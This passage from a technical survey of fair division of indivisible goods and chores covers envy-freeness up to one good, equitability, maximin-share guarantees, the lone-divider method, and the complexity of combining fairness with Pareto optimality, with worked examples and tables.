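| Agents 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

In an EQ1 allocation every agent has at least one good, because if one had nothing, the other two could have only one each, and some goods would be left over. If agent 1 had two goods, her value after losing one would be at least 1.4, while agent 2 or agent 3 would have a value of only 1, which violates EQ1. So agent 1 has exactly one good. If it is a, her value is 1.4 and the other two average 1.5. If it is another good, her value is 2.2 and they average 3.5. Agent 1's value is therefore below the average of the other two in every EQ1 allocation, and so her expected value is below their average expected value in every lottery over these allocations.

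Bhaskar and colleagues proved that a suitable lottery exists if and only if, for all weights λ₁, …, λₙ that sum to zero, some EQ1 allocation satisfies λ₁v₁(A₁) + … + λₙvₙ(Aₙ) ≥ 0. The example violates this condition with weights 1, −½ and −½. Each EQ1 allocation can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the agents' values, and lotteries over these allocations give every point in their convex hull. If the hull misses the line where all coordinates are equal, a hyperplane separates the two, and its coefficients are weights that violate the condition.

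Deciding whether an instance has such a lottery is weakly NP-complete for three agents and strongly NP-complete when the number of agents is unlimited. The problem is in NP because a lottery over at most n + 1 allocations is enough. For a fixed number of agents, a pseudo-polynomial algorithm lists every combination of values that an EQ1 allocation can produce and uses linear programming to look for a mixture with equal expected values. With normalized valuations, such a lottery is guaranteed to exist for any number of agents if EQ1 is weakened to allow adding a good to the poorer agent as well as removing one from the richer agent.

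For two agents with normalized valuations, Hosseini and colleagues showed that there is always a lottery that is both EF and EQ ex ante and EF1 ex post. It uses an earlier result by Maria Kyropoulou, Warut Suksompong and Alexandros Voudouris, who showed how to split the goods into two bundles so that each agent would satisfy EF1 with either one. A coin flip decides who gets which bundle, so each agent expects half of their total value. EF1 can't be strengthened to EFX here. If agent 1 values three goods at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and agent 2 values them at 1, 0 and 0, every EFX allocation gives agent 2 a value of 1 and agent 1 at most 0.9, so no lottery over EFX allocations is EQ ex ante.

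Exact fairness ex ante can also lower the value that agents expect. In the four-good instance used to introduce the criteria, {a} and {b, c, d} are such a pair of bundles, so the coin flip chooses between the crossed and the matched allocation, and each agent expects a value of 5. The matched allocation is already envy-free and equitable, and it gives both agents 6 for certain.

For normalized binary goods, where every agent wants the same number k of goods, and any number of agents n, a lottery can give each agent every good with probability 1/n while ensuring that she always receives k/n of the goods she wants, rounded up or down. This lottery is EF and EQ ex ante and EQ1 ex post. It can't always be made EF1 ex post as well, because the instance with 113 agents has no allocation that is both EF1 and EQ1. If the agents' wishes are laminar, however, there is always a lottery that is EF and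 EQ ex ante and both EF1 and EQ1 ex post.

Ankang Sun and Bo Chen proved the same for restricted-additive chores, even without normalization. Their lottery always gives each chore that some agent doesn't mind to such an agent, splits the rest into n bundles that are EF1 for everyone, and rotates these bundles among the agents. A lottery that is EF and EQ ex ante cannot always be EFX or EQX ex post, even with binary valuations. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both dislike one chore, and only agent 1 dislikes another. In every EFX or EQX allocation, each agent does one chore, so agent 1 always has a value of −1. To be equitable ex ante, the lottery must always give agent 2 the chore that they both dislike, and she then envies agent 1. This instance is not normalized, and for normalized binary chores it is open whether a lottery can be EF and EQ ex ante and EFX and EQX ex post.

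Stronger guarantees are possible for binary chores when ex-ante equitability is not required. *Revisiting EFX and fPO Allocations for Binary Chores* (2026) gives a lottery in which every outcome is both EFX and fPO. The lottery starts from one such allocation and randomly reassigns chores while preserving both properties.

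## Can everyone get a guaranteed share while envy stays small?

An agent's maximin share (MMS), unlike envy and equitability, does not depend on what the other agents receive. In some instances no allocation gives every agent her MMS, so researchers usually aim for a fraction of it. An allocation is α-MMS if every agent's bundle is worth at least α times her MMS. In this section the items are goods.

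### Why neither guarantee implies the other

An EF1 allocation can give an agent far less than her maximin share. Suppose three agents all value five goods at 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Each agent's maximin share is 3, because she can split the goods into {3}, {3} and {1, 1, 1}. The allocation {3, 1}, {3, 1}, {1} is EF1, since each larger bundle without its best good is worth 1, the same as the smallest bundle. But the agent with one good gets a third of her maximin share. Akrami and Rathi (2024) describe the same construction for n agents in *Achieving Maximin Share and EFX/EF1 Guarantees Simultaneously*, where one agent gets 1/n of her maximin share.

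Every EF1 allocation gives each agent at least 1/n of her maximin share. If we remove from each of the other n − 1 bundles the good that EF1 allows an agent to ignore, each of those bundles is worth at most as much to her as her own. All the remaining goods together, including her own, are therefore worth at most n times her bundle. Her maximin partition has n parts and we removed at most n − 1 goods, so at least one part contains none of the removed goods. That part is worth at least her maximin share and at most n times her bundle.

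EFX gives a better guarantee, since every EFX allocation gives each agent at least 4/7 of her share. With many agents, though, an EFX allocation can give someone no more than about 0.59 of her share.

Conversely, giving every agent a full maximin share does not limit envy. If three agents value five goods at 1 each, everyone's share is 1. Giving three goods to one agent and one good to each of the others gives everyone their share, but the agents with one good still envy the first even if one of her goods is removed. With n agents and 2n − 1 such goods, one agent can hold n goods while everyone else holds one.

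### How much of the share is possible without limiting envy

In *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, Huang and Zhou (2025) proved that every instance has a 7/9-MMS allocation, the best fraction known for an arbitrary number of agents. Earlier work had raised the figure from 2/3 to 3/4 and then to 10/13. Their algorithm finds the allocation in polynomial time, and the number of steps does not depend on the size of the values. Since maximin shares are NP-hard to compute, it starts with a target of 1/n of each agent's total value, which is never below her maximin share. It then lowers the targets of any agents it fails to satisfy.

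No method can guarantee everyone more than 20/21 of their maximin share in every instance. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, found an instance with four agents and eleven goods in which every allocation leaves someone with at most that fraction. But higher guarantees are possible with many agents. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, proved that for any fraction below 1, every instance with enough agents has an allocation that gives everyone at least that fraction. The guarantee approaches 1 slowly, however, because for every large number of agents n, Ezra and Garbuz constructed instances in which every allocation leaves someone short of their full share by a fraction of order 1/(log n)² or more.

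Deciding whether an instance has an exact MMS allocation is Δ₂ᴾ-complete even for five agents, according to *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (2026). Δ₂ᴾ is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer using a solver for NP problems. Here, the algorithm can use the solver to find each agent's share by binary search, and then to check whether some allocation gives everyone her share.

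Most algorithms for MMS alone rely on two techniques that fail when envy also matters. The first replaces the instance with an ordered one, in which all agents rank the goods the same way, and then converts the resulting allocation back. No agent loses value in the conversion, but the bundles change, which may increase envy. The second gives an agent a satisfactory bundle and then stops considering her, although she may envy bundles formed later.

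### The lone-divider method

Akrami and Rathi avoided both techniques. They proved that every instance has a complete allocation that is 2/3-MMS and EF1, and a partial allocation, which may leave some goods unassigned, that is 2/3-MMS and EFX. The best previous guarantees were 4/7-MMS with EF1 and 1/2-MMS with partial EFX.

They started from an older algorithm that guarantees 2/3-MMS and ignores envy. Here, an agent accepts a bundle if it is worth at least 2/3 of her maximin share.

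1. **Divide.** Choose any agent who has no bundle yet. If r agents have no bundle, she divides the remaining goods into r bundles, all of which she accepts.
2. **Match.** Match some of these r agents to bundles they accept, so that no unmatched agent accepts a matched bundle.
3. **Repeat.** The matched agents take their bundles, and the others start again with the goods that remain.

To see why the division is always possible, scale the divider's values so that her share is 1, and suppose that k agents already have bundles, each worth less than 2/3 to her. She starts with a partition of all the goods into n parts worth at least 1 each. A part that has lost at most 1/3 to the k bundles is still worth at least 2/3, so she can use it as a bundle. A part that has lost more than 1/3 but at most 2/3 is still worth at least 1/3, so she can merge two such parts into one bundle. She discards any part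 that has lost more than 2/3. Let n₁ be the number of parts that lost more than 1/3 but at most 2/3, and n₂ the number she discards. The total loss is at least n₁/3 + 2n₂/3, but it is less than 2k/3, so n₁/2 + n₂ is less than k. She can therefore form at least n − k bundles, one for each agent who still needs one.

The matching exists by Hall's theorem. If the agents cannot each get a bundle they accept, there is a set of bundles for which fewer agents accept at least one bundle than there are bundles in the set. In a smallest such set, with s bundles, exactly s − 1 agents accept at least one bundle, and each of them can be given a different bundle they accept. The other agents accept none of the bundles in the set. Since the divider accepts every bundle, at least one agent is matched.

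To control envy, Akrami and Rathi added two steps between dividing and matching.

1. **Shrink.** Remove goods from each proposed bundle for as long as some agent without a bundle still accepts what is left.
2. **Upgrade.** Check whether any agent who already has a bundle would envy a proposed bundle even after it lost some good. If so, find a smallest part of the proposed bundle that some such agent prefers to her own, give it to her, return her old bundle to the pool, and divide again.

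These steps keep the allocation EFX. A newly matched agent doesn't envy anyone who got a bundle in an earlier round, because she did not accept those bundles. She also doesn't envy another newly matched agent once any good is removed from that agent's bundle, because no agent without a bundle would have accepted the shrunken bundle minus a good. The upgrades remove any such envy from agents who already had bundles. Each upgrade makes one agent better off and leaves the other agents' bundles unchanged, so the process ends.

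For example, in the four-good instance used to introduce the criteria, the shares are 4 and 5, so agent 1 accepts bundles worth at least 8/3 and agent 2 accepts those worth at least 10/3. Suppose agent 1 proposes {a} and {b, c, d}. Shrinking can remove d, because agent 1 still values {b, c} at 3. The matching might then give {b, c} to agent 1 and {a} to agent 2, which is EFX but leaves d unallocated. To allocate d, Akrami and Rathi run envy-cycle elimination, which preserves EF1 and never lowers anyone's value. That algorithm reached the same partial allocation when run on this instance earlier, and it finishes the same way here.

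Nobody knows whether leaving goods over is necessary, since the existence of complete EFX allocations for four or more agents is open. *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) shows that a complete allocation can give each agent a bundle worth at least 0.6477 times any other bundle with any one good removed. Akrami and Rathi also showed that, for some p < n, one can leave over p goods that no agent prefers to her own bundle and still give each agent the larger of 2/3 and 1/(2 − p/n) of her share. This guarantee exceeds 2/3 when more than n/2 goods are left over, but one cannot choose p with their method.

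The proof that 2/3-MMS can be combined with EFX or EF1 shows only existence, because its method uses exact maximin shares. If 2/3 is relaxed to 2/3 − ε for a constant ε, the method runs in pseudo-polynomial time. If the envy condition is also relaxed slightly, it runs in polynomial time.

### The residual maximin share

This argument uses the number 2/3 only to prove that the divider can always form enough bundles. *The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* (Akrami, Feige and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the largest threshold for which this step works. An agent's residual maximin share (RMMS) is the largest number t such that, for every k < n, if we remove any k disjoint bundles that she values at less than t each, she can split the remaining goods into n − k bundles worth at least t each to her.

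If agents accept bundles worth at least their RMMS, then each agent still waiting values every bundle already given away at less than her RMMS. By the definition of RMMS, any of these agents can therefore act as the divider. So every instance with monotone valuations has a partial EFX allocation that gives everyone at least her RMMS, and a complete EF1 allocation that does the same, even where a complete EFX allocation may not exist.

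The RMMS can be smaller than the MMS. Suppose three agents each value six goods at 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The MMS is 4, from splitting the goods into three bundles of {3, 1}. But if another agent takes {1, 1, 1}, which is worth 3, the two remaining agents must share three goods worth 3 each, so one of them gets a single good. The RMMS is therefore 3.

With additive valuations, the RMMS is always at least 2/3 of the MMS and can be arbitrarily close to that bound. For an odd number n of agents, take n large goods worth 2n each and n(n − 1) small goods worth 1 each. The MMS is 3n − 1. If (n − 1)/2 agents take 2n small goods each, the n large goods remain for (n + 1)/2 agents, so at least one of them gets at most one large good. The RMMS is therefore at most 2n, and 2n/(3n − 1) approaches 2/3 as n grows. The lone-divider method could guarantee everyone 7/9 of her MMS only by restricting which bundles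 agents can take.

For submodular valuations, the RMMS may be as little as 1/n of the MMS. Suppose there are n groups of n goods, and a bundle's value is the number of groups it includes a good from. The MMS is n, since each bundle can contain one good from every group. But each whole group is worth only 1, so if n − 1 agents each take one, the remaining goods are worth only 1.

### Epistemic EFX and EFL

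Instead of complete EFX allocations, one can ask for two weaker properties at once. One of them, envy-freeness up to one less-preferred good (EFL), requires that any envy disappear after removing some good that the envious agent values no more than her own bundle. It makes an exception when the envied bundle has at most one good that she values. EFL is stricter than EF1. The allocation {3, 1}, {3, 1}, {1} above is EF1 but not EFL, because the good that must be removed is worth 3 to an agent whose bundle is worth 1.

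Epistemic EFX (EEFX) is based on what an agent could believe if she saw only her own bundle. A bundle is feasible for her if the remaining goods can be split into n − 1 bundles, none of which she would envy after any good was removed. An allocation is epistemic EFX if each agent's bundle is feasible for her. Every EFX allocation satisfies both EFL and epistemic EFX. Researchers knew that each property could always be met separately, but not whether both could always be met together. An instance where no allocation met both would have shown that EFX allocations need not exist for additive valuations.

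Akrami, Feige and colleagues proved that every instance with additive valuations has a complete allocation that is both epistemic EFX and EFL, and hence also EF1. The proof is difficult because a bundle can be infeasible even when a less valuable one is feasible. Suppose two agents divide goods worth 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The four small goods, worth 4 in total, form a feasible bundle because the other bundle, {4, 4}, is worth 4 after losing a good. The bundle {4, 1} is worth 5 but is not feasible, because the other bundle is still worth 6 after losing a small good.

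They therefore defined the strong EEFX share as the smallest value such that every bundle worth at least that much is feasible. The minimum EFX share (MXS), an older benchmark, is the value of the least valuable feasible bundle. For additive valuations, these shares satisfy MXS ≤ strong EEFX share ≤ RMMS ≤ MMS, and each inequality can be strict:

| Share | What it measures | Two agents; goods 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Two agents; goods 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | Three agents; goods 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 |
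|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXS | Value of the least valuable feasible bundle | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Strong EEFX share | Value from which every bundle is feasible | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| RMMS | Largest threshold at which any agent can always divide | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MMS | Most an agent can secure by dividing all the goods | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The main step in the proof is to show that the RMMS is at least the strong EEFX share. Suppose first that nobody has taken any goods. Assume also that no two bundles have the same value, which tiny changes to the values can ensure. Let T be an agent's most valuable infeasible bundle, so any bundle worth more than T meets her strong EEFX share. We can split the other goods into n − 1 parts that are EFX according to her values, which is always possible because only one valuation is involved. Since T is infeasible, some part Y is worth more than T even without some good g, and we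 can choose Y and g so that Y − g is as valuable as possible. By EFX, every other part is worth at least as much as Y − g. Moving g from Y to T therefore gives n bundles that are all worth more than T. By a longer argument, enough such bundles remain after other agents take any k bundles worth less than the strong EEFX share.

The lone-divider method can therefore give everyone her strong EEFX share in a partial EFX allocation. Any agent who prefers a single leftover good to her whole bundle then swaps her bundle for it, and this repeats until nobody wants to swap. Envy-cycle elimination completes the allocation by assigning the remaining goods. Each good it adds is worth no more to any agent than her own bundle, so the result is EFL.

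This proof gives only an exponential-time algorithm. For restricted additive valuations, where each good has a fixed value and each agent values it at either that amount or zero, Akrami, Feige and colleagues found an O(m²)-time algorithm that guarantees epistemic EFX and EF1, but not EFL. It doesn't use the lone-divider method.

### Polynomial-time versions

An agent's RMMS is weakly NP-hard to compute, and so is a division that achieves it. Akrami, Ashuri and Mehlhorn (2026), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Simultaneous Share-Based and Envy-Based Guarantees*, replaced the RMMS with a lower threshold that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute. The divider can then go through the goods from most to least valuable, always adding the next one to the bundle that is worth least so far.

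The resulting algorithm finds a complete EFL allocation in polynomial time and gives every agent at least 2n/(3n − 1) of her AnyPrice share. This share is the value of the best bundle she can afford with a budget of 1/n when the prices of the goods add up to 1 and are as unfavorable to her as possible. It is never below her MMS, because at least one of the n bundles in her maximin partition costs no more than 1/n. The algorithm therefore gives everyone more than 2/3 of her MMS while satisfying EFL, and hence EF1, exactly.

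It also gives everyone at least 1 − ε of her MXS, for any chosen ε > 0. Guaranteeing the full MXS together with EFL takes pseudo-polynomial time, and the same is true of the full RMMS only when the number of agents is fixed. One approach to achieving the full MXS in polynomial time is to find a threshold between the MXS and the RMMS, but this is weakly NP-hard for three or more agents.

### Ordinal shares

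Besides taking a fraction of the MMS, one can lower the benchmark by having each agent divide the goods into more bundles. An agent's 1-out-of-d share is the most she can guarantee herself by splitting the goods into d ≥ n bundles and receiving the worst one. Whether a bundle meets this benchmark depends only on how she ranks bundles, not on their exact values. Neither benchmark is always higher. If n agents divide n equally valuable goods, everyone's 1-out-of-(n + 1) share is zero, while 2/3 of her MMS is positive. But in the example with goods worth 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the 1-out-of-4 share is 3, which is more than 2/3 of the MMS of 4.

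Every EF1 allocation gives each agent her 1-out-of-(2n − 1) share. As above, removing one suitable good from each of the other n − 1 bundles leaves goods worth at most n times her own bundle in total. If she splits all the goods into 2n − 1 parts, at least n parts contain none of the removed goods, so one of these parts is worth no more than her bundle. Feige and Grinberg (2026) proved in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* that, without any limit on envy, a 1-out-of-d share with d = n + O(log² n) is always achievable for every agent.

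The following results guarantee low envy and a 1-out-of-d share in a single allocation of all the goods. They come from *The Golden Ratio* (Hosseini and Pathak, 2026) and *Simultaneous Ordinal Maximin Share and Envy-Based Guarantees* (Akrami and Reichert, 2026). Here φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio.

| Instances | Envy | d | d for 30 agents | What the result gives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
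| All additive | EF1 | ⌊φn⌋ | 48 | Existence | Hosseini and Pathak |
| Agents agree on which n goods are best | EF1 | ⌈3n/2⌉ | 45 | Existence | Akrami and Reichert |
| Ordered | EFX | ⌈3n/2⌉ | 45 | Existence | Akrami and Reichert |
| Ordered | EF1 | 4⌈n/3⌉ | 40 | Existence | Akrami and Reichert |
| Each agent has only two values for goods | EFX | ⌈(7n − 1)/6⌉ | 35 | Polynomial-time algorithm | Hosseini and Pathak |

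For ordered instances, Akrami and Reichert fill bags with goods in decreasing order of value. An agent without a bag claims one as soon as it reaches her share, and an agent who already has a bag can swap it for one she prefers. The last good added to a bag is its least valuable, and nobody wanted the bag before that good was added, so the allocation is EFX. The algorithm requires each agent's 1-out-of-d share, which is NP-hard to compute.

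When agents agree only on which n goods are best, Akrami and Reichert use the lone-divider method but require every bundle to contain exactly one of those goods. This prevents agents from taking bundles of only small goods, as in the example that separated the RMMS from the MMS.

Hosseini and Pathak deal with the same problem for all additive instances by setting aside valuable goods in advance. Suppose one of five agents values seven goods at 0.9 each and seven at 0.1 each, so that her 1-out-of-7 share is 1. If another agent takes all seven small goods, the rest can form only three bundles worth at least 1 to her, but four agents still need one. If each agent instead starts with one good that she values at 0.9, she needs only another 0.1, which any of the nine remaining goods provides. The lone-divider method then allocates more goods to meet these smaller demands.

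Suitable goods cannot always be set aside for everyone. When they can't, Hall's theorem identifies a group of agents who value few goods highly. These agents can act as dividers in the early rounds, and after that any remaining agent can. Hosseini and Pathak do not give a polynomial bound on the running time.

If each agent has only two possible values for goods, exact MMS allocations always exist, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one. Hosseini and Pathak's algorithm for this case guarantees EFX, but only the weaker share in the table. In each round, it matches as many agents as possible to goods they value highly. It then makes some of the matched agents skip later rounds, so agents who missed out can catch up by collecting goods they value less.

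## How hard is it to be fair and efficient at once?

A fair allocation can still waste goods, and Pareto optimality (PO) rules out such waste. PO combines easily with any guarantee that an agent judges by her own value alone, such as a share, because an improvement that hurts nobody cannot push her below her share. We can start with an allocation that gives everyone 7/9 of her maximin share and improve it until no improvement is left, so every instance has a PO allocation with this guarantee. Envy, however, also depends on what the other agents hold, so a trade that benefits two agents can make a third envious.

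### Exact envy-freeness

Deciding whether an envy-free (EF) allocation exists is NP-complete, and checking whether a given allocation is Pareto optimal (PO) is coNP-complete, even for two agents with additive valuations. Finding an EF allocation therefore doesn't prove that an allocation that is both EF and PO exists.

The question is whether there is an allocation A such that, for every allocation B, A is envy-free and B does not dominate it. Questions of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, some easily checked condition holds?" make up the class Σ₂ᴾ. Researchers expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the hardest of these, the Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems, even if it could get any NP question answered in one step.

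The problem is easier if we replace PO with maximum welfare, the highest total value of any allocation. An algorithm with a solver for NP problems can find this maximum by binary search, using the solver to check whether some allocation has a total of at least t. It then checks whether some envy-free allocation reaches the maximum. This puts the problem in Δ₂ᴾ, which also contains the question of whether an MMS allocation exists. If all values are small, there are few possible totals, so the algorithm can check them all at once instead of waiting for each answer before choosing the next query. The problem is then in Θ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable with polynomially many queries made all at once. With PO there is no such total to search for, because each of two allocations may be better for somebody.

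Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang showed in 2008 that deciding whether an EF and PO allocation exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for monotone valuations. Bart de Keijzer and co-authors extended this to additive valuations in 2009. Bu and Tao (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, determined how the difficulty depends on the number of agents and the type of valuation. In their results below, every entry other than P means the problem is complete for that class.

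| Valuations | EF + PO, two agents | EF + PO, fixed number of agents | EF + PO, any number | EF + maximum welfare, fixed number | EF + maximum welfare, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, values 0 and 1 | P | P | NP | P | NP |
| Additive, a few small whole values | P | P | Σ₂ᴾ | P | NP |
| Additive, any values | NP | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | NP | NP |
| Monotone, each good adds a small whole value | Θ₂ᴾ | Θ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Θ₂ᴾ | Θ₂ᴾ |
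| Monotone, any values | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₂ᴾ |

With additive valuations, an allocation has maximum welfare exactly when each good goes to an agent who values it most. This is easy to check, so the problem stays in NP. The problem with PO is also in NP when all values are 0 or 1, because an allocation is then PO if every good that somebody wants goes to someone who wants it. If values can also be 2 and the number of agents is unlimited, the problem with PO is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. In Bu and Tao's proof, an improvement is a set of transfers that exists only if a certain graph contains a subgraph in which every vertex has exactly three edges.

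In the special case of two additive agents, an agent is free of envy exactly when she gets at least half of her total value. Pareto improvements never lower either agent's value, so making them repeatedly from an EF allocation leads to one that is both EF and PO. An allocation that is both therefore exists if and only if an EF allocation does. Deciding whether one exists is thus in NP, although checking whether a given allocation is PO is still coNP-complete.

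This argument fails for three agents, as the following instance shows.

| | a | b | c | d | e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Giving {a, c} to agent 1, {b, d} to agent 2 and {e} to agent 3 is envy-free. If agents 1 and 2 exchange a and b, agent 1's value rises from 4 to 6 and agent 2's from 2 to 3. But agent 3 then envies agent 1, because agent 3 values {b, c} at 4 and its own bundle at only 3.

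The only other EF allocation gives a to agent 3, who has no use for it. An agent who envies no one gets at least a third of her total value, so agent 1 needs b or c, and agent 3 then needs e. Agent 1 can't have both b and c, because agent 3 would envy her. If agent 1 has a, agent 2 can reach a third of her total only with b and d, which gives the allocation above. If agent 1 doesn't have a, her bundle is worth 3 to her, and she would envy anyone who held the other of b and c together with a or e. Agent 3 has e, so that other good goes to agent 2. Then a must go to agent 3, and agent 2 again needs b and d.

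Cole and Tao (2019), in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations*, proved that some lottery over allocations is both EF and PO ex ante, for any number of agents and any valuations. Their proof gives each agent a weight and considers the lotteries that maximize the weighted sum of expected values, all of which are PO. It then shifts weight toward agents who envy others. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some weights and some lottery need no further adjustment, and nobody envies anyone in that lottery. But finding such a lottery can be impractical, because two agents with submodular valuations who each know only their own values may have to exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of goods.

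### Maximizing the product of values

If we relax EF to EF1, fairness and efficiency become compatible for additive goods. Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors proved that an allocation is both EF1 and PO if it maximizes the product of the agents' values, which economists call Nash welfare. (Strictly, Nash welfare is the nth root of the product, which has the same maximizers. If every allocation leaves someone with a value of 0, one first gives a positive value to as many agents as possible and then maximizes the product of their values.)

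The allocation is PO because any Pareto improvement would raise the product. To see that it is EF1, suppose that agent i would still envy agent j after any one good was removed from j's bundle. Among the goods in Aⱼ that i values, let g be the one with the smallest ratio vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g). This ratio is at most vⱼ(Aⱼ)/vᵢ(Aⱼ), so if j gives g to i, the fraction of her value that j loses, vⱼ(g)/vⱼ(Aⱼ), is at most vᵢ(g)/vᵢ(Aⱼ). For i, g makes up a fraction vᵢ(g)/(vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)) of her new value. Since i would still envy j without g, vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) is less than vᵢ(Aⱼ), so this fraction is larger than the one j loses. The transfer therefore raises the product, which contradicts the assumption that the allocation maximizes it.

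An allocation that maximizes the sum of values may not be EF1. Haris Aziz and co-authors showed that deciding whether at least one such allocation is EF1 is NP-complete, except with two agents, when it takes polynomial time.

Maximum Nash welfare, the largest possible product of the agents' utilities, is hard to compute. If two agents have the same valuation, the product is largest when they split the goods as evenly as possible, so finding it solves PARTITION. The problem is NP-hard even if only three different values occur. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) describes a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves about 0.346 of the maximum Nash welfare, but nobody has shown that allocations with nearly maximal Nash welfare are EF1.

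### Using prices

In 2018, Siddharth Barman, Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy and Rohit Vaish found another way to reach EF1 and PO. They put a price on each good and let each agent hold only goods that give her the most value per unit of price. They also proved that an allocation that is EF1 and fractionally Pareto optimal (fPO) always exists, but did not show how to find one. Garg and Murhekar (2022) gave an algorithm for finding one in *Computing Pareto-Optimal and Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods*.

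Let αᵢ be the most value per unit of price that agent i can get from any good. No bundle is worth more to her than αᵢ times its price, and a bundle is worth exactly that much if it contains only goods that achieve αᵢ.

- The allocation is fPO. Divide each agent's value by αᵢ and add up the results. The sum is the total price of all the goods, and no other allocation can have a higher sum, even if it splits goods. But a Pareto improvement would raise the sum.
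- Suppose each bundle costs at least as much as any other bundle without its most expensive good. Then vᵢ(Aᵢ) = αᵢp(Aᵢ) ≥ αᵢp(Aⱼ − g) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ − g), where p is the price and g is the most expensive good in Aⱼ, so the allocation is EF1.

The algorithm therefore only has to make the prices of the bundles roughly equal.

1. **Start.** Give each good to an agent who values it most, and set its price to that value.
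2. **Transfer.** Take an agent whose bundle has the lowest price. If an agent whose bundle is too expensive holds a good that offers the first agent her best value per unit of price, move the good to her. The transfer can also go through a chain of agents, each of whom receives a good of this kind.
3. **Raise prices.** If no such chain exists, raise the prices of all goods held by the agent with the cheapest bundle, and by the agents that chains from her do reach, by the same factor. Stop when a new good becomes one of the best offers for any of them, or when the bundles' prices are close enough.

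For example, suppose agent 1 values each of six goods at 5, while agent 2 values good a at 3 and the other five at 2. Agent 1 starts with everything, at a price of 5 per good. Good a is agent 2's best offer, so it moves to her, and the bundles then cost 25 and 5. None of the other goods is a best offer for agent 2 yet, so the algorithm raises the price of a to 7.5. Every good now gives agent 2 a value of 0.4 per unit of price. Two more goods then move to agent 2, so each agent has three goods, and the bundles cost 15 and 17.5. Without a, agent 2's bundle costs 10, which is less than agent 1's, so the algorithm stops.

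The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of agents, the number of goods m and the number of different totals that an agent's bundle can be worth. With arbitrary values, the algorithm is pseudo-polynomial. But if each agent uses at most k different values, as when people rate goods on a short scale, there are at most (m + 1)ᵏ totals, so the algorithm takes polynomial time for any fixed k. Maximizing the product is NP-hard even when k is 3.

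Garg and Murhekar also proved that finding an EF1 and fPO allocation belongs to PLS, the class of problems solvable by step-by-step improvement. Every instance has a solution that is easy to check, since linear programming can verify fPO in polynomial time. The search problem therefore can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, but it is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Fair and Efficient Balanced Allocation for Indivisible Goods* (Kawase and Mahara, March 2026) still calls this an important open question, even for EF1 and ordinary PO. Polynomial-time algorithms exist when the number of agents is fixed or when the agents have at most two different valuations. One also exists for all goods with additive valuations if PROP1 replaces EF1.

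### Adding equitability

When every good has positive value to every agent, an allocation that is both EQ1 and PO always exists, because the leximin allocation satisfies both. Computing a leximin allocation is NP-hard even if all the values are small. Freeman and colleagues used prices to find an EQ1 and PO allocation in pseudo-polynomial time, comparing the agents' values instead of the prices of their bundles. Garg and Murhekar strengthened the guarantee from PO to fPO.

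When agents can value goods at zero, an allocation that is both EQ1 and PO may not exist, and deciding whether one does is strongly NP-hard. The proof reduces from 3-PARTITION, which asks whether 3r integers can be divided into r groups of three that each sum to T. In the reduction, r agents value 3r goods at the given integers, and one more agent values only two additional goods, each at T. Nobody else values those two goods, so PO gives her both. She still has T after losing one, so EQ1 requires each of the other agents to have at least T, which is possible only if the integers can be divided in this way.

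Requiring EF1, EQ1 and PO together can fail even if any two of them are compatible. Suppose there is one good a and five identical goods b:

| | a | Each b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Agent 2 | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Here is an allocation for each pair of criteria:

| Criteria met | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1 and EQ1 | a and two b's | two b's | one b |
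| EF1 and PO | a | two b's | three b's |
| EQ1 and PO | a | four b's | one b |

If an allocation met all three criteria, PO would require that agent 1 get no b, since she doesn't value it, and that agent 3 not get a. If agent 2 had a, agent 1 would have value 0, so EQ1 would allow agent 3 only one b and agent 2 none, leaving four b's over. So agent 1 has a. If agent 3 had two or more b's, she would still have at least 10 after losing one, while agent 2 would have at most 3. If agent 3 had none, she would have 0, while agent 2 would have 4 after losing one. EQ1 therefore requires that agent 3 have exactly one b and agent 2 have four. But agent 3 values her own b at 10 and agent 2's b's at 30 even after one is removed, which violates EF1.

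Even when every value is positive, an allocation that is EF1, EQ1 and Pareto optimal may not exist. The instance with three agents and six goods that ruled out EF1 and EQ1 together has only positive values. Freeman and colleagues showed that deciding whether such an allocation exists is strongly NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time for binary valuations. For two agents with normalized valuations and positive values, the leximin allocation satisfies all three properties, and even EFX and EQX.

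### EFX and Pareto optimality

This is the instance in which Mahabadi and colleagues found a conflict between EFX and PO without any zero values:

| | x | y | a | b | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
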